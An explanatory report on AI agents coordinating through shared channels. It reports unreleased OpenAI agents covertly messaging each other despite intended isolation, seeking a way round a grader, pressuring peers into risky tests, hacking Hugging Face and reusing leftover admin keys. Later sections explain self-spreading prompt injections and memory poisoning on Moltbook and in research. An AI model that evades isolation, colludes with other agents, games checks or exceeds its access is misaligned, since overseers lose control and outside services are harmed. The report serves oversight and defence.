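Within hours of the first message, the agents had an answer that the grader would have accepted, as far as METR understands. They didn't trust it because they had read a paper about the test and expected an additional check, which OpenAI hadn't switched on. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for a way round it that they probably didn't need. The board made it easy for them to share the belief that the check was active, and copies that had drawn the same conclusion from the same paper were unlikely to question it.

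### Risks taken for the group

Agents volunteered even for experiments that could end their runs or make them fail their own tasks. In one early case, agents wanted to find out what made their computing environments restart. One urged agent 53927 to try an action that might crash it for good, while the others watched the board. Agent 53927 agreed, announced the test and never reported back. Ten minutes later, the others concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

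Such a test can benefit the group overall even when it hurts the volunteer's own chances. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving its own task, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The volunteer gives up 0.05 expected successes, and the others gain three in total. This only explains the behaviour of an agent that cares about the total, since a purely selfish one would leave the risk to others. METR watched for such free-riding and didn't notice any.

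Many volunteers also believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have and the grader would reject them anyway. Recruiters looked for agents in this position or agents that had almost used up their budgets. One volunteer still had a very large budget and worried about giving it up, but decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

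Recruiters also pressured other agents. Agent KAM1196A promised to run an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent told it that the grader would fail it anyway, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A reluctantly agreed, but METR didn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

The habit of helping probably came from training. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work and exchange information when they have an official tool for this. Most training and evaluation runs don't include such a tool, and OpenAI says it intends the models to stay isolated in them. In its technical report, OpenAI suggests that the models generalised from the official tool to channels they found on their own. Its review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but that more serious cases, such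 as agents sharing data they were supposed to keep private, rose sharply.

Not every agent put the group first. The agent that had proposed the experiment on the grader prepared a version for its own final submission, but deleted it minutes before the end because it judged the risk to its task too high. METR found its examples of sacrifice by searching for agents that helped others, and it does not report how many refused. The examples show that some agents would accept a loss for the group, but not how common this was.

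### The drop in activity on 12 July

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Activity on the board fell steeply and did not recover during the period METR studied.

Many ordinary agents disappeared along with the leaders, so the group may not have depended on its leaders. METR thinks an outside process probably stopped them all, because none had discussed running out of budget together. The attack had also produced little that helped with the grader, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

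The survivors' actions suggest that they could manage without the old coordinators. On 13 July, a new coordinator called CDA23 organised work on the package store itself, and the agents obtained administrator access to it that day. Some also began to sign their messages after cases of mistaken identity. A proper test would stop only the coordinators in one group and the same number of randomly chosen agents in another, then compare how quickly each group recovered.

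Stopping a group's agents, including its leaders, also doesn't remove what they have written down for later agents. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the signing convention. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access.

### Limits of the investigation

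METR and Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They settled on seven questions with OpenAI, which set the period, could remove any non-public information from the report, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth around $400,000. It says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

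Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the records it read date from 7 July or later. METR didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what happened after 13 July. The only detailed account of these points is OpenAI's own, which METR didn't check.

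METR also admits to a subtler conflict of interest. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by the report's conclusions.

METR had about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read them. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, they didn't say plainly that an agent had given a malicious change a harmless description. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them. About 7% of the records also contained entries that agents had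 faked, all of them apparently small tests.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The counts of messages and files come from simple text searches of a near-complete copy of the board, and METR matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in its records. The figures of 700 attackers and 10% of assignments, and the claims about the agents' motives, all depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. The individual stories are the least certain, because the analysis agents selected them and may have made the group look more impressive or better organised than it was.

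### Four agents that were never told of each other

The July agents had learned to look for other agents and recognized when they had found them. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shared memory is enough to connect agents that have no reason to suspect that others are present. The researchers, at Tampere University in Finland, ran their experiments in October and November.

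Each run had four agents, all copies of one model, and a store that the prompt described as a place to save intermediate work. The prompt didn't mention other agents. Two of the agents had ordinary arithmetic problems, and the other two each had half of a joint problem. In one run, the first of these two had to add up the digits of 861298 to get C_B, and the second had to add up the digits of 659838 to get C_A. Both had to report C_A times C_B, but neither knew the other's number.

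All four agents looked in the store and found it empty. The pair then saved their results, C_B = 34 and C_A = 39. When they checked again, each saw an entry named after the value it was missing, read it and submitted the right answer, 1,326. Meanwhile, the other two agents both saved their results under the name "eighth_term", so the second result overwrote the first. The first agent read back 77, which it hadn't written, decided that the value was wrong and correctly answered 52.

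The table gives the results of the original experiment. Totals differ because the researchers ran some models more often and excluded runs with technical failures.

| Model | Runs in which an agent read another's entry | Runs in which both halves of the pair succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
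| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

More capable models weren't consistently more likely to coordinate. Models differed mostly in whether they saved their intermediate results. When another agent's entry was visible, agents read it in 493 of 501 runs.

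A second researcher rebuilt the experiment using only a written description and found much the same pattern. GPT-5.4 was an exception because the rebuilt experiment rejected nearly all its replies as invalid. When the researcher also rewrote the prompts, both halves of the pair succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra, so the exact rates depend heavily on the set-up.

The best evidence that the shared store made the difference comes from a version in which each agent had a private one. With the same prompts and tools, the pair succeeded in none of the runs, compared with 49 and 47 out of 50 in the two versions of the experiment with a shared store. Removing the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt had almost as large an effect. GPT-6 Astra agents then read another agent's entry in one run out of 50 instead of all 50, because they looked in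 the store only once, before their partner had written anything.

Abrahamsson and colleagues call this coordination, but in a weak sense. The task supplied the names C_A and C_B, so both agents used them, and an agent that found the missing value could have taken it for a note of its own. There is no evidence that either agent meant to communicate. The July agents addressed each other, divided up work and argued about rules, which takes much more than reading a number. The Tampere result is still worrying for anyone who wants to keep agents apart, since it shows that information can pass between them even if neither is trying to send it.

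### Separating and logging shared stores

A designer who wants isolated agents therefore has to treat every store they share as a possible channel, whatever its purpose. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating such stores, dividing them into namespaces and keeping logs. Separation gives each agent, or each run, its own store. A namespace is a section of a larger store reserved for one agent. Namespaces keep agents from overwriting each other's "eighth_term", but they isolate agents only if the agents also can't read or list each other's sections.

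Developers share package stores because thousands of agents need the same files, and downloading them separately for each agent would be slow. One compromise between sharing and separation is a common library that only a trusted program can change, with a private area for anything an agent writes. The library must also hide each agent's requests from the others, because the July agents first noticed each other through traces of this kind.

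Blocking one use of a shared store isn't enough. When OpenAI rebuilt its store on 6 July, it removed the shared credential agents had used and blocked the routes it knew they had exploited. The agents' earlier board had used files, but their new one used folder names. After the attack, OpenAI removed the store from the agents' environment. It also says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services agents can still reach.

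Logs can show who wrote what, though they don't prevent communication. METR had to search the agents' own records to match messages to their authors and reconstruct many of the message times. A log kept outside the agents' reach that identified each writer and reader would have supplied the authors and times. It would also show unusual patterns, such as one agent repeatedly reading folders that another has just created.

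Somebody also has to act on the warning. OpenAI's staff knew in late June that agents were using the store as a message board, but let the evaluation continue because they didn't recognise how much it mattered. OpenAI now has automatic monitors that read agents' reasoning, and it expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. It says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, after missing the earlier signs, but a day would have been enough to stop the attack.

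## How the agents dealt with impersonation on their board

Anyone who could write to the agents' board could post under any name. A handle was just text typed into a message, and nothing tied it to the agent that usually used it. Accounts on the package store wouldn't have helped much, because OpenAI had originally given the agents one shared login, which could show that a visitor belonged to the group but not which member it was.

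Mix-ups were likely even without an attacker, because copies with the same task often had similar handles, such as 23619B and 23619E. METR at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project, and until its third visit it wasn't sure that each handle belonged to a single agent. An agent could also fail to recognise its own messages, because restarting its computing environment returned its memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages it had written but didn't remember sending, and nothing on the board distinguished them from forgeries.

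At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent admitted on the board that it had confused two handles, posted as another agent and triggered an action by mistake. A different agent worried in its reasoning about deliberate forgery, because "names can be posted by anyone". The agents seem to have introduced signatures because of the mistaken post and the worry about forgery. METR describes no confirmed case of an agent deliberately posing as another.

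### Signing the important messages

CDA23, the agent coordinating work on the package store that day, announced that future GO messages, which told others to go ahead, would need a signature "due spoof0723". The number is probably the time of the mix-up, 07:23. CDA23's public key appeared on the board ten minutes later. METR believes CDA23 wanted agents to be able to prove who they were when they gave a GO, HOLD or VETO, but METR didn't trace the agent's reasoning.

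The agents used Ed25519, a standard digital signature scheme. An agent generates a pair of keys, posts the public key beside its handle and adds a signature to the end of each important message. Readers check the signature with the public key. An Ed25519 public key takes 43 characters and a signature takes 86, so both fit in a folder name.

An example with small numbers shows why the check works. Everyone agrees to use powers of 2 and to keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. An agent picks 3 as its private key and publishes 2³ = 8. To sign a message, it picks a fresh secret number, 5, and calculates 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9. This is R. It puts R, its public key and the message through a publicly known scrambling function, which gives a number k, say 4. It then calculates s = 5 + 4 × 3 = 17. The signature is R and s.

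The reader knows neither 3 nor 5 but can calculate k, and checks whether

2ˢ = R × 8ᵏ.

Both sides leave a remainder of 18, because 2¹⁷ = 2⁵ × (2³)⁴. If somebody changes the message so that k becomes 5, the right-hand side leaves a remainder of 6 and the check fails. With numbers this small, anyone could find the private key by trial and error. Ed25519 applies the same idea to points on a curve, with roughly 10⁷⁵ possible keys.

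Other agents adopted the scheme quickly. One verified CDA23's first signed message, then a signed plan that asked some agents to wait and a signed question. At about 08:00 it reported that the signatures were valid and that it would wait. Another agent made its own key pair, which it planned to use only for high-stakes orders and acknowledgements. By 09:51, at least 19 agents had posted public keys, all within two hours and twenty minutes. They signed 429 messages by the end of the day. CDA23 signed 90 of these, and three agents signed only one each.

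Signed messages made up about 0.7% of the 63,363 non-file messages in METR's count, but this percentage understates how much the agents used signatures. The total covers several days, and all the signed messages date from the last one. It also leaves out automatic logs and the messages that METR classified as coordination, such as holds and vetoes, which most needed signatures. With both included, the share is 0.6%. The share of orders after 07:33 that carried a signature would be a better measure, but METR doesn't report it.

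The figure of 429 is a fairly reliable minimum. METR searched for messages that ended in what looked like a signature, then had an AI agent test them against the 19 public keys. This method could miss signatures in an unusual format, but it should reject random strings.

It is less clear how often readers checked the signatures. One agent considered whether to verify a message apparently signed by an agent called FRESHX, then decided to run the script. It later reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation, but METR found no evidence that it had checked the signature. Trusting unchecked signatures can be worse than having none, because a forger could add 86 random characters to an order to make it look more trustworthy. In a safer design, the program that fetches messages would check every signature and mark the invalid ones before the model reads the messages.

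CDA23's rule also protected only agents that knew about it. A newcomer that hadn't read the announcement might still have obeyed an unsigned GO.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the writer of a message holds the private key that matches a particular public key, so two messages that pass the check with the same public key came from the same key holder. Signatures would probably have exposed the accident on 13 July, because an agent that typed the wrong handle would have signed with its own key, and the check against the other agent's key would have failed.

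An invented example shows what the scheme doesn't prove. FERN coordinates a group of agents, and MOSS deletes old files when FERN tells it to. FERN posts a public key, then a signed message: "GO, MOSS may delete folder 7." MOSS finds the signature valid and deletes the folder.

MOSS can't be sure that the real FERN posted the key. If an impostor had claimed the name five minutes earlier, MOSS would have accepted the impostor's key and later rejected FERN's as a forgery. Security engineers call this approach trust on first use. A reader accepts the first key it sees under a name and accepts only that key from then on. This gives good protection only against attackers who arrive after the reader has accepted the real key. Programs for logging in to remote computers commonly work this way, asking the user to accept a new server's key once and giving a warning if it changes.

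The standard fix is a trusted registry, a list of which public key belongs to which agent, maintained by somebody the agents have reason to trust and can't overrule. Whoever launches the agents can best create one, because they can register each agent's key before it sends any messages. The July agents had no such registry, and could hardly have asked OpenAI for one, because OpenAI intended them to have no contact at all. An agent that joined later had to take the keys from the board, which was on a store where other agents had gained administrator access. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board only on 20 July, so METR can't rule out later changes.

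After the first deletion, MOSS becomes more careful and asks for approval from two other agents. ASH and REED both send signed approvals. But FERN may hold all three keys, since making another key pair takes a fraction of a second. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. The July board had keys under the names LD62943C and NEWLD62943E. The names suggest two agents with the same task, but the keys alone can't establish whether there were two agents or one. For the same reason, the 19 keys establish only that there were 19 identities, not how many agents held them.

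Extra identities are especially useful to an attacker in a group that follows majorities. In the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, 35 stubborn agents produced a lasting change in the opinion of 50 others. On an open board, one agent with 35 keys could pose as all 35. A registry can prevent this by giving each agent exactly one key. If one person can register many agents, the registry also needs to record who runs each one, so that MOSS can require approvals from different owners.

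The next day, the group puts new work in folder 7. Somebody copies FERN's old GO message, including the signature, into MOSS's mailbox. The signature is still valid because the text hasn't changed, so MOSS deletes the new work. This is called a replay, and the attacker doesn't need a key to do it. Even without an attacker, an agent that arrived late could mistake an old order for a new one, because the July board listed messages by name instead of by time.

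A counter prevents replays. FERN numbers its orders, and MOSS rejects any order whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. But MOSS has to remember that number, and if its memory reverts to an earlier state, it may accept the same order twice. A timestamp with an expiry time doesn't depend on MOSS's memory in the same way, but it requires the agents' clocks to agree roughly. Many July messages included a time of day, such as OS2113 for 21:13, which would expose most replays if it were part of the signed text. But the tag has no date, so the message would look fresh again at 21:13 the next day.

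Even a fresh order from the real FERN can be wrong. FERN may have misread a list and told MOSS to delete the group's only copy of its results, or FERN may be lying. The signature makes it harder for FERN to deny the order afterwards, but cryptography can't establish that what FERN says is true, so MOSS still has to look in the folder before deleting it.

Finally, a thief may copy FERN's private key and send orders that pass every check. The package store had this problem on 19 July, when it accepted administrator credentials that agents had signed with a key earlier agents had left behind. FERN therefore needs a way to cancel the old key and replace it. Signing the new key with the old one isn't enough, because the thief can do the same and may do it first. An unsigned announcement isn't enough either, because anybody can post one. FERN could ask the registry to make the change, or use a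 backup key that it registered in advance and stored elsewhere. An agent that loses its key in a restart needs the same procedure.

A registry would close more of these gaps than a better signature algorithm, even if the group also used encryption or attestation. But the group would again depend partly on a central party, since whoever ran the registry could exclude an agent or give its name to an impostor.

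### Damaged and altered files

A signature on a message doesn't protect a separate file the message mentions. This matters because nearly a quarter of the files METR identified on the board were incomplete or damaged. These files averaged 314 pieces on the board, compared with 138 for the files METR could decode, as one would expect if a single bad piece can spoil a file.

Compressed archives failed most often, at 23%, while only four of 217 Python programs did. Archives may have been larger, and a missing piece often makes the rest unreadable. But the true difference may be smaller, because METR could recognise a damaged archive by the distinctive code at its start, while a plain text file with missing pieces is harder to identify as a file at all. Some files were incomplete because the sender apparently stopped partway through. METR's figures also depend on its own decoding software, and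 the agents may have been able to read some files that METR couldn't.

Many agents numbered the pieces and gave the total, so a reader could see if piece 17 of 40 was missing. To check whether somebody has changed piece 17, the reader needs a hash, a short value calculated from a file's entire contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, but capitalizing the first letter changes that to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

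Two of the July agents used hashes to guard a file in the store. One asked the other to check the file every five seconds and upload it again if it was missing or had the wrong hash, and offered to do the same in return. The other agreed and reported that its checks were running. METR believes they wanted the file to stay in place even if one of them crashed.

Comparing a file's hash with the expected hash is only useful if the expected hash comes from a trusted source. If FERN leaves a program and its hash in the same folder, anybody who can replace the program can also replace the hash, and MOSS's check will still pass. FERN can avoid this by putting the hash in a signed message. If MOSS has a reliable copy of FERN's public key, one signature protects the whole file, even if FERN posts it in 300 pieces.

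With a hash of the whole file, MOSS can detect that something is wrong but not where. FERN could instead publish a hash for each piece, so that MOSS can ask for only the damaged ones. For 300 pieces, the list of hashes would be about 19,000 characters, far too long for one folder name, so FERN would post the list as a separate file and sign that file's hash.

Once MOSS has all the pieces of the program, it also has to decide whether to run it. A malicious program can arrive complete and unaltered, with a valid signature from the agent that wrote it.

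## Moltbook and messages that spread from agent to agent

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums, while people may only read. It is open to agents from any owner, running any model, whereas the agents on the July board all worked for one company and nearly all ran the same model. Within days of the launch, the site's own count of registered agents reached 1.5 million, over a thousand times the number that used the July board.

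### How agents join, read and post

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent working in the background on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent joins. The owner installs a "skill", a text file that explains how to use the site. The agent registers with a single request, and the owner confirms the registration by email and with a post on X.

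The skill also tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a checklist that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default. At each heartbeat, the agent downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and follows it step by step. It checks the latest posts, may comment on one, and may write its own. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners also shape what their agents post by writing the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules.

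### How many agents were independent

The figure of 1.5 million greatly overstates the number of independent participants. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security firm Wiz, which gained access to the site's database, counts about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site didn't limit registrations, and a simple program could create millions of accounts, so probably a few owners had enormous numbers of agents and most had one or two. The site also couldn't tell whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person with a script. It later added a puzzle that language models solve faster than people, but a person can have a model solve it.

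Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 120,811 accounts that posted at least once in the 40 days to 9 March, about 8% of the number registered by the end of January.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify the accounts that acted without human prompting. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, and a person who tells it to post makes the intervals less regular. Li therefore scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of four, four and four hours give a score of 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours give a score above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as influenced by humans.

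This method probably undercounts autonomous agents. The checklist lets an agent decide whether to post, so an agent that posts only occasionally will have irregular gaps between posts even without human involvement. Li's main check uses an outage after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that their owners were paying attention, but it doesn't show that the owners wrote the posts.

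The evidence of manipulation is clearer. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to within a second, and their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. Li also traced six widely noticed phenomena, such as a religion based on crustaceans, and none started with a clearly autonomous account. The site probably had thousands of independent participants, and at most not much above 17,000.

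### The exposed database

On 31 January, Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser. Publishing such a key is safe if the database checks what each visitor may see, but Moltbook hadn't switched these checks on, so anyone who found the key could read and change the whole database, about 4.75 million records. Schlicht had said that an AI wrote all of the site's code.

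| Exposed data | Number | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' login tokens | 1.5 million | Post and send messages as any agent |
| Email addresses | 35,000 | Contact owners or try to deceive them |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Read them and use any passwords or keys in them |

The number of email addresses is uncertain. Wiz also reports 17,000 owners and 29,631 additional addresses from a sign-up list for another product, or more than 46,000 in total. Perhaps many owners had no address on file. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, but the counts come from Wiz.

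A thief with the login tokens could impersonate any agent, including the best-known ones. Agents had also shared keys for OpenAI's services in some of the private messages. A thief could use these to run models at the owner's expense, and Moltbook could not cancel the keys.

Visitors could alter posts as well as read them, and Wiz proved it by editing one. Altering posts was the more dangerous ability because thousands of agents read posts on the site. An attacker could have added instructions for those agents to a popular post that appeared to come from an agent with a good reputation.

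Moltbook took several attempts to close the database, finishing a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it at 21:48 UTC. By 23:29, outsiders could no longer read the tables of agents and owners, and by 00:13 the private messages were closed too. At 00:31 Wiz found it could still edit posts, and Moltbook blocked those edits at 00:44. Wiz then found more exposed tables, including the sign-up list, and Moltbook secured the last of them at 01:00.

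The site also went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled all login tokens. Cancelling them was as important as closing the database, because a stolen token would otherwise have kept working. Wiz doesn't report whether anyone else copied data or changed posts before the repair.

### One database and one instruction file

Moltbook's agents ran on thousands of separate computers, so an attacker who broke into one would have gained only the agents on it. But their accounts, posts, private messages and votes were all in one database, so a single mistake exposed every account. An attacker could also have faked a majority by changing the votes. If suspicious agents had asked each other about it on Moltbook, the attacker could have changed their answers in the same database. If agents had signed their posts with keys kept on their own computers, readers with the right public keys could at least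 have detected altered text.

The instruction file on Moltbook's server was another single point of failure. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes in 41 archived copies of the site's instructions and traced the biggest swings in activity to them. In early February, agents wrote 2.2 million comments in one day. A week later they were writing up to 148,897 posts a day but fewer than 10,000 comments. Redesigning the checklist in March halved the number of posts. Agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist.

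Whoever controls this file is therefore almost a central controller, although owners can configure their agents to ignore it. Wiz doesn't list the file among the things it could change. If an attacker had replaced the file, agents on the default schedule would have downloaded the new version within half an hour.

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum, and the site is still running. By June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, but only about 207,000 (7%) had a verified human owner. Securing the database couldn't stop agents from giving away credentials, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found keys and login tokens in public posts.

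### Whether the agents coordinated

Agents on Moltbook mostly posted without holding conversations. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. On Reddit, a similar site for people, authors take part in roughly 30% to 40% of their own discussions. In 85.6% of Moltbook discussions, no reply received a reply. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks. The researchers' program missed some deeply nested comments, so the agents may have conversed somewhat more than these figures suggest, though probably not enough to change the overall finding.

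Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, searched 60,045 technical discussions from the first three weeks for joint work. They found only 164 in which at least three agents exchanged five or more comments over at least half an hour. They rated 11 of these (6.7%) as successful, and on average the group discussions scored worse than similar ones with a single agent.

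The low number of discussions is more informative than the success rate. Yee and Koh's score depends mainly on whether a discussion contains working code and tests, so agents that solved a problem in words would almost certainly fail. Yee and Koh also acknowledge that longer group discussions may have been about harder problems.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that Moltbook's agents failed to coordinate because they had no shared task that mattered, whereas the July agents had a hard task, a common obstacle and a stake in the outcome. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the July agents also ran a model trained for collaboration and could work for days without a break. Moltbook agents visited briefly, followed a checklist and left. They had general advice to be sociable, but it didn't require them to come back and read the replies.

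### How fast a self-spreading message can travel

Agents that don't work together can still pass harmful text to each other. A prompt injection is text, for example in an email or a post, that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. A self-spreading message adds an instruction to pass the message on, so the attacker only has to deceive the first agent directly.

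If every agent that has the message passes it to one new agent per round, the number of carriers doubles each round, growing from 1 to 1,048,576 in 20 rounds. If a round is one 30-minute heartbeat, this takes ten hours. After five hours, only 1,024 agents have the message, about one in a thousand of the final total, so a monitor could easily miss it while there was still time to stop it.

Real agents sometimes refuse to pass a message on, and they lose old messages from memory. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes both in a simple model. In each round, all the agents pair up at random. One agent in each pair asks a question, the other answers, and the message can pass only from asker to answerer. The infection rate, *b*, is the chance that an asker with the message passes it to an answerer without it. The recovery rate, *r*, is the chance that a carrier loses the message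 in a given round.

Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the message. A pair has a carrier asking and a non-carrier answering with probability *c*(1 − *c*), and there are half as many pairs as agents. The share in the next round is therefore

*c*ₙₑₓₜ = *c* + ½*bc*(1 − *c*) − *rc*.

While carriers are rare, 1 − *c* is almost 1, so their number multiplies by about 1 + *b*/2 − *r* each round. The message dies out if

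*b* ≤ 2*r*.

The factor of 2 appears because a carrier asks the question in only half of the rounds on average. If *b* is larger than 2*r*, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2*r*/*b*. With *b* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1, the number of carriers grows by 30% per round at first, and eventually 75% of the agents have the message. If *r* rises to 0.4, the message disappears, no matter how many agents had it at the start.

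Equivalently, the message dies out if each carrier infects at most one other agent on average. A carrier keeps the message for 1/*r* rounds on average and infects *b*/2 agents per round while few others have it, so it infects *b*/(2*r*) agents in total. This number can be much higher on a public forum because one post reaches many agents. If each carrier writes one post that 500 agents read, the message dies out only if at most one in 500 readers passes it on.

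### Experiments from 2024

Gu and colleagues tested their model with agents running LLaVA-1.5, a small model that can read images. Each agent had an album of recent images. In each pair, one agent chose an image from its album and sent it with a question, and the other saved the image. The researchers made small changes to one image so that agents would choose it whatever the topic and then produce a harmful sentence they had picked. They calculated these changes using the model's weights, which are public. In a group of 256 agents, one started with the image, and about 94% had produced the sentence by round 16.

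In their largest simulation, nearly all of one million agents did so within 27 to 31 rounds. But to save computing time, the researchers first gave the image to 1,024 agents. Even at the model's fastest growth rate, 50% per round, the image would have needed about 17 more rounds to spread from one agent to 1,024. The simulation therefore supports the claim that such an image can spread through a million agents, but not that it can do so from a single agent in 31 rounds.

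A written instruction to spread harmful text infected none of the LLaVA agents. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) found that such instructions worked much better on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are more capable models. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The message reached all the agents in about 5 turns in the smallest town and 11 in the largest.

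In a separate test with agents arranged in a chain, attacks succeeded more often with GPT-4o than with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often garbled the message or failed to act on it. GPT-4o was better at recognising attacks, so a more capable model can be harder to infect but more dangerous once infected.

These models are long out of date, and their infection rates are a poor guide to current agents, which probably resist crude attacks better but also copy text more accurately. There is some indirect evidence from 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that Moltbook agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to others, which suggests a low infection rate for ordinary posts, though a message designed to spread could have a higher one. Li cites a count by the Simula Research Laboratory that found prompt injections in 2.6% of Moltbook's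 content, so attempts were common, but the count doesn't show how often agents obeyed. The July agents readily passed on assignments from others, which suggests that current agents can spread a request quickly when it fits their goals.

### Poisoned memory

A message lasts longer if an agent stores it in memory. In Lee and Tiwari's towns, each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by importance scores that a model had assigned. The original attack message scored 1.94 out of 10, so agents retrieved other memories instead, and the message stopped spreading after about three turns. When the researchers added text that influenced the rating, the score rose to 10 and the message spread to every agent. Each retrieval also made the memory count as recent, so the agent was more likely to retrieve it again.

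Poisoning a shared memory means planting a false or malicious entry where other agents will read it later. This is worse than infecting one agent, because restarting the agents doesn't remove the entry, and they read it again. The keys and code that the July agents left in OpenAI's package store also outlasted those agents.

A shared entry also breaks the condition for a message to die out. Suppose agents never infect each other, but in each round 5% of those without the message pick it up from a shared file. If 20% of carriers recover per round, the share of carriers settles where new infections and recoveries balance:

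0.05 × (1 − *c*) = 0.20 × *c*,

which gives *c* = 20%. The infection rate between agents is zero, yet a fifth of the group always has the message. It disappears only when somebody removes the entry, so a shared memory needs a record of earlier versions and a way to restore one. That record has to be outside the agents' control, or an infected agent could alter it too.

### Defences and their costs

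One defence is to treat messages from other agents as data instead of instructions. If another agent writes "the backup is finished, delete the old copy", the receiving agent should treat the first part as a claim to check and the second as a request it may refuse. But a model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, and Lee and Tiwari found that marking outside text stopped hardly any attacks on its own.

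A stricter method is to have the program that runs the agent block certain actions, such as spending money or sending a password, once the agent has read messages from strangers. This works even if a message fools the model. But the agent then needs a person's approval for some legitimate jobs, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email. Refusing all requests from other agents would be safer still, but it would make it nearly impossible for agents to divide up work.

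Another defence is to mark where text came from. Lee and Tiwari put the sender's name before every message from an agent, which adds only a few tokens but on its own reduced the success of attacks by just 5%. A special symbol marking text from agents stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers adapted their message to the symbol. Using names and symbols together blocked all attacks, and combining names with an instruction never to change the user's request let through 3%. However, the researchers wrote the attacks by hand, and an attacker who studied the combined defence might get past it too. Labels also tend to get lost when an agent summarises several messages in its own words.

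Limits on forwarding lower the number of agents each carrier can infect. If every message reaches ten new agents and the channel allows two forwards after the original, the message reaches at most 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 agents. The main drawback is that an urgent warning would stop at the same point. An agent could also restart the count by posting the same content as a new message. A limit on how many messages each agent may send is harder to evade, but it fails if anyone can open a thousand accounts. On Moltbook, rate limits changed agents' behaviour immediately while advice did not, which suggests building such limits into the site's software.

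Agents can also read less often. If the number of carriers doubles at every heartbeat, a message takes ten hours to reach a million agents with a 30-minute heartbeat and 80 hours with a four-hour one. The longer interval gives people more time to notice and respond, but it delays useful messages equally. Abrahamsson and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they removed the instruction to check the workspace again. The GPT-6 Astra agents read less, and about three quarters of them never saved their own result after finding the store empty. This would have hindered a malicious message, but it also kept the agents from solving their joint problem.

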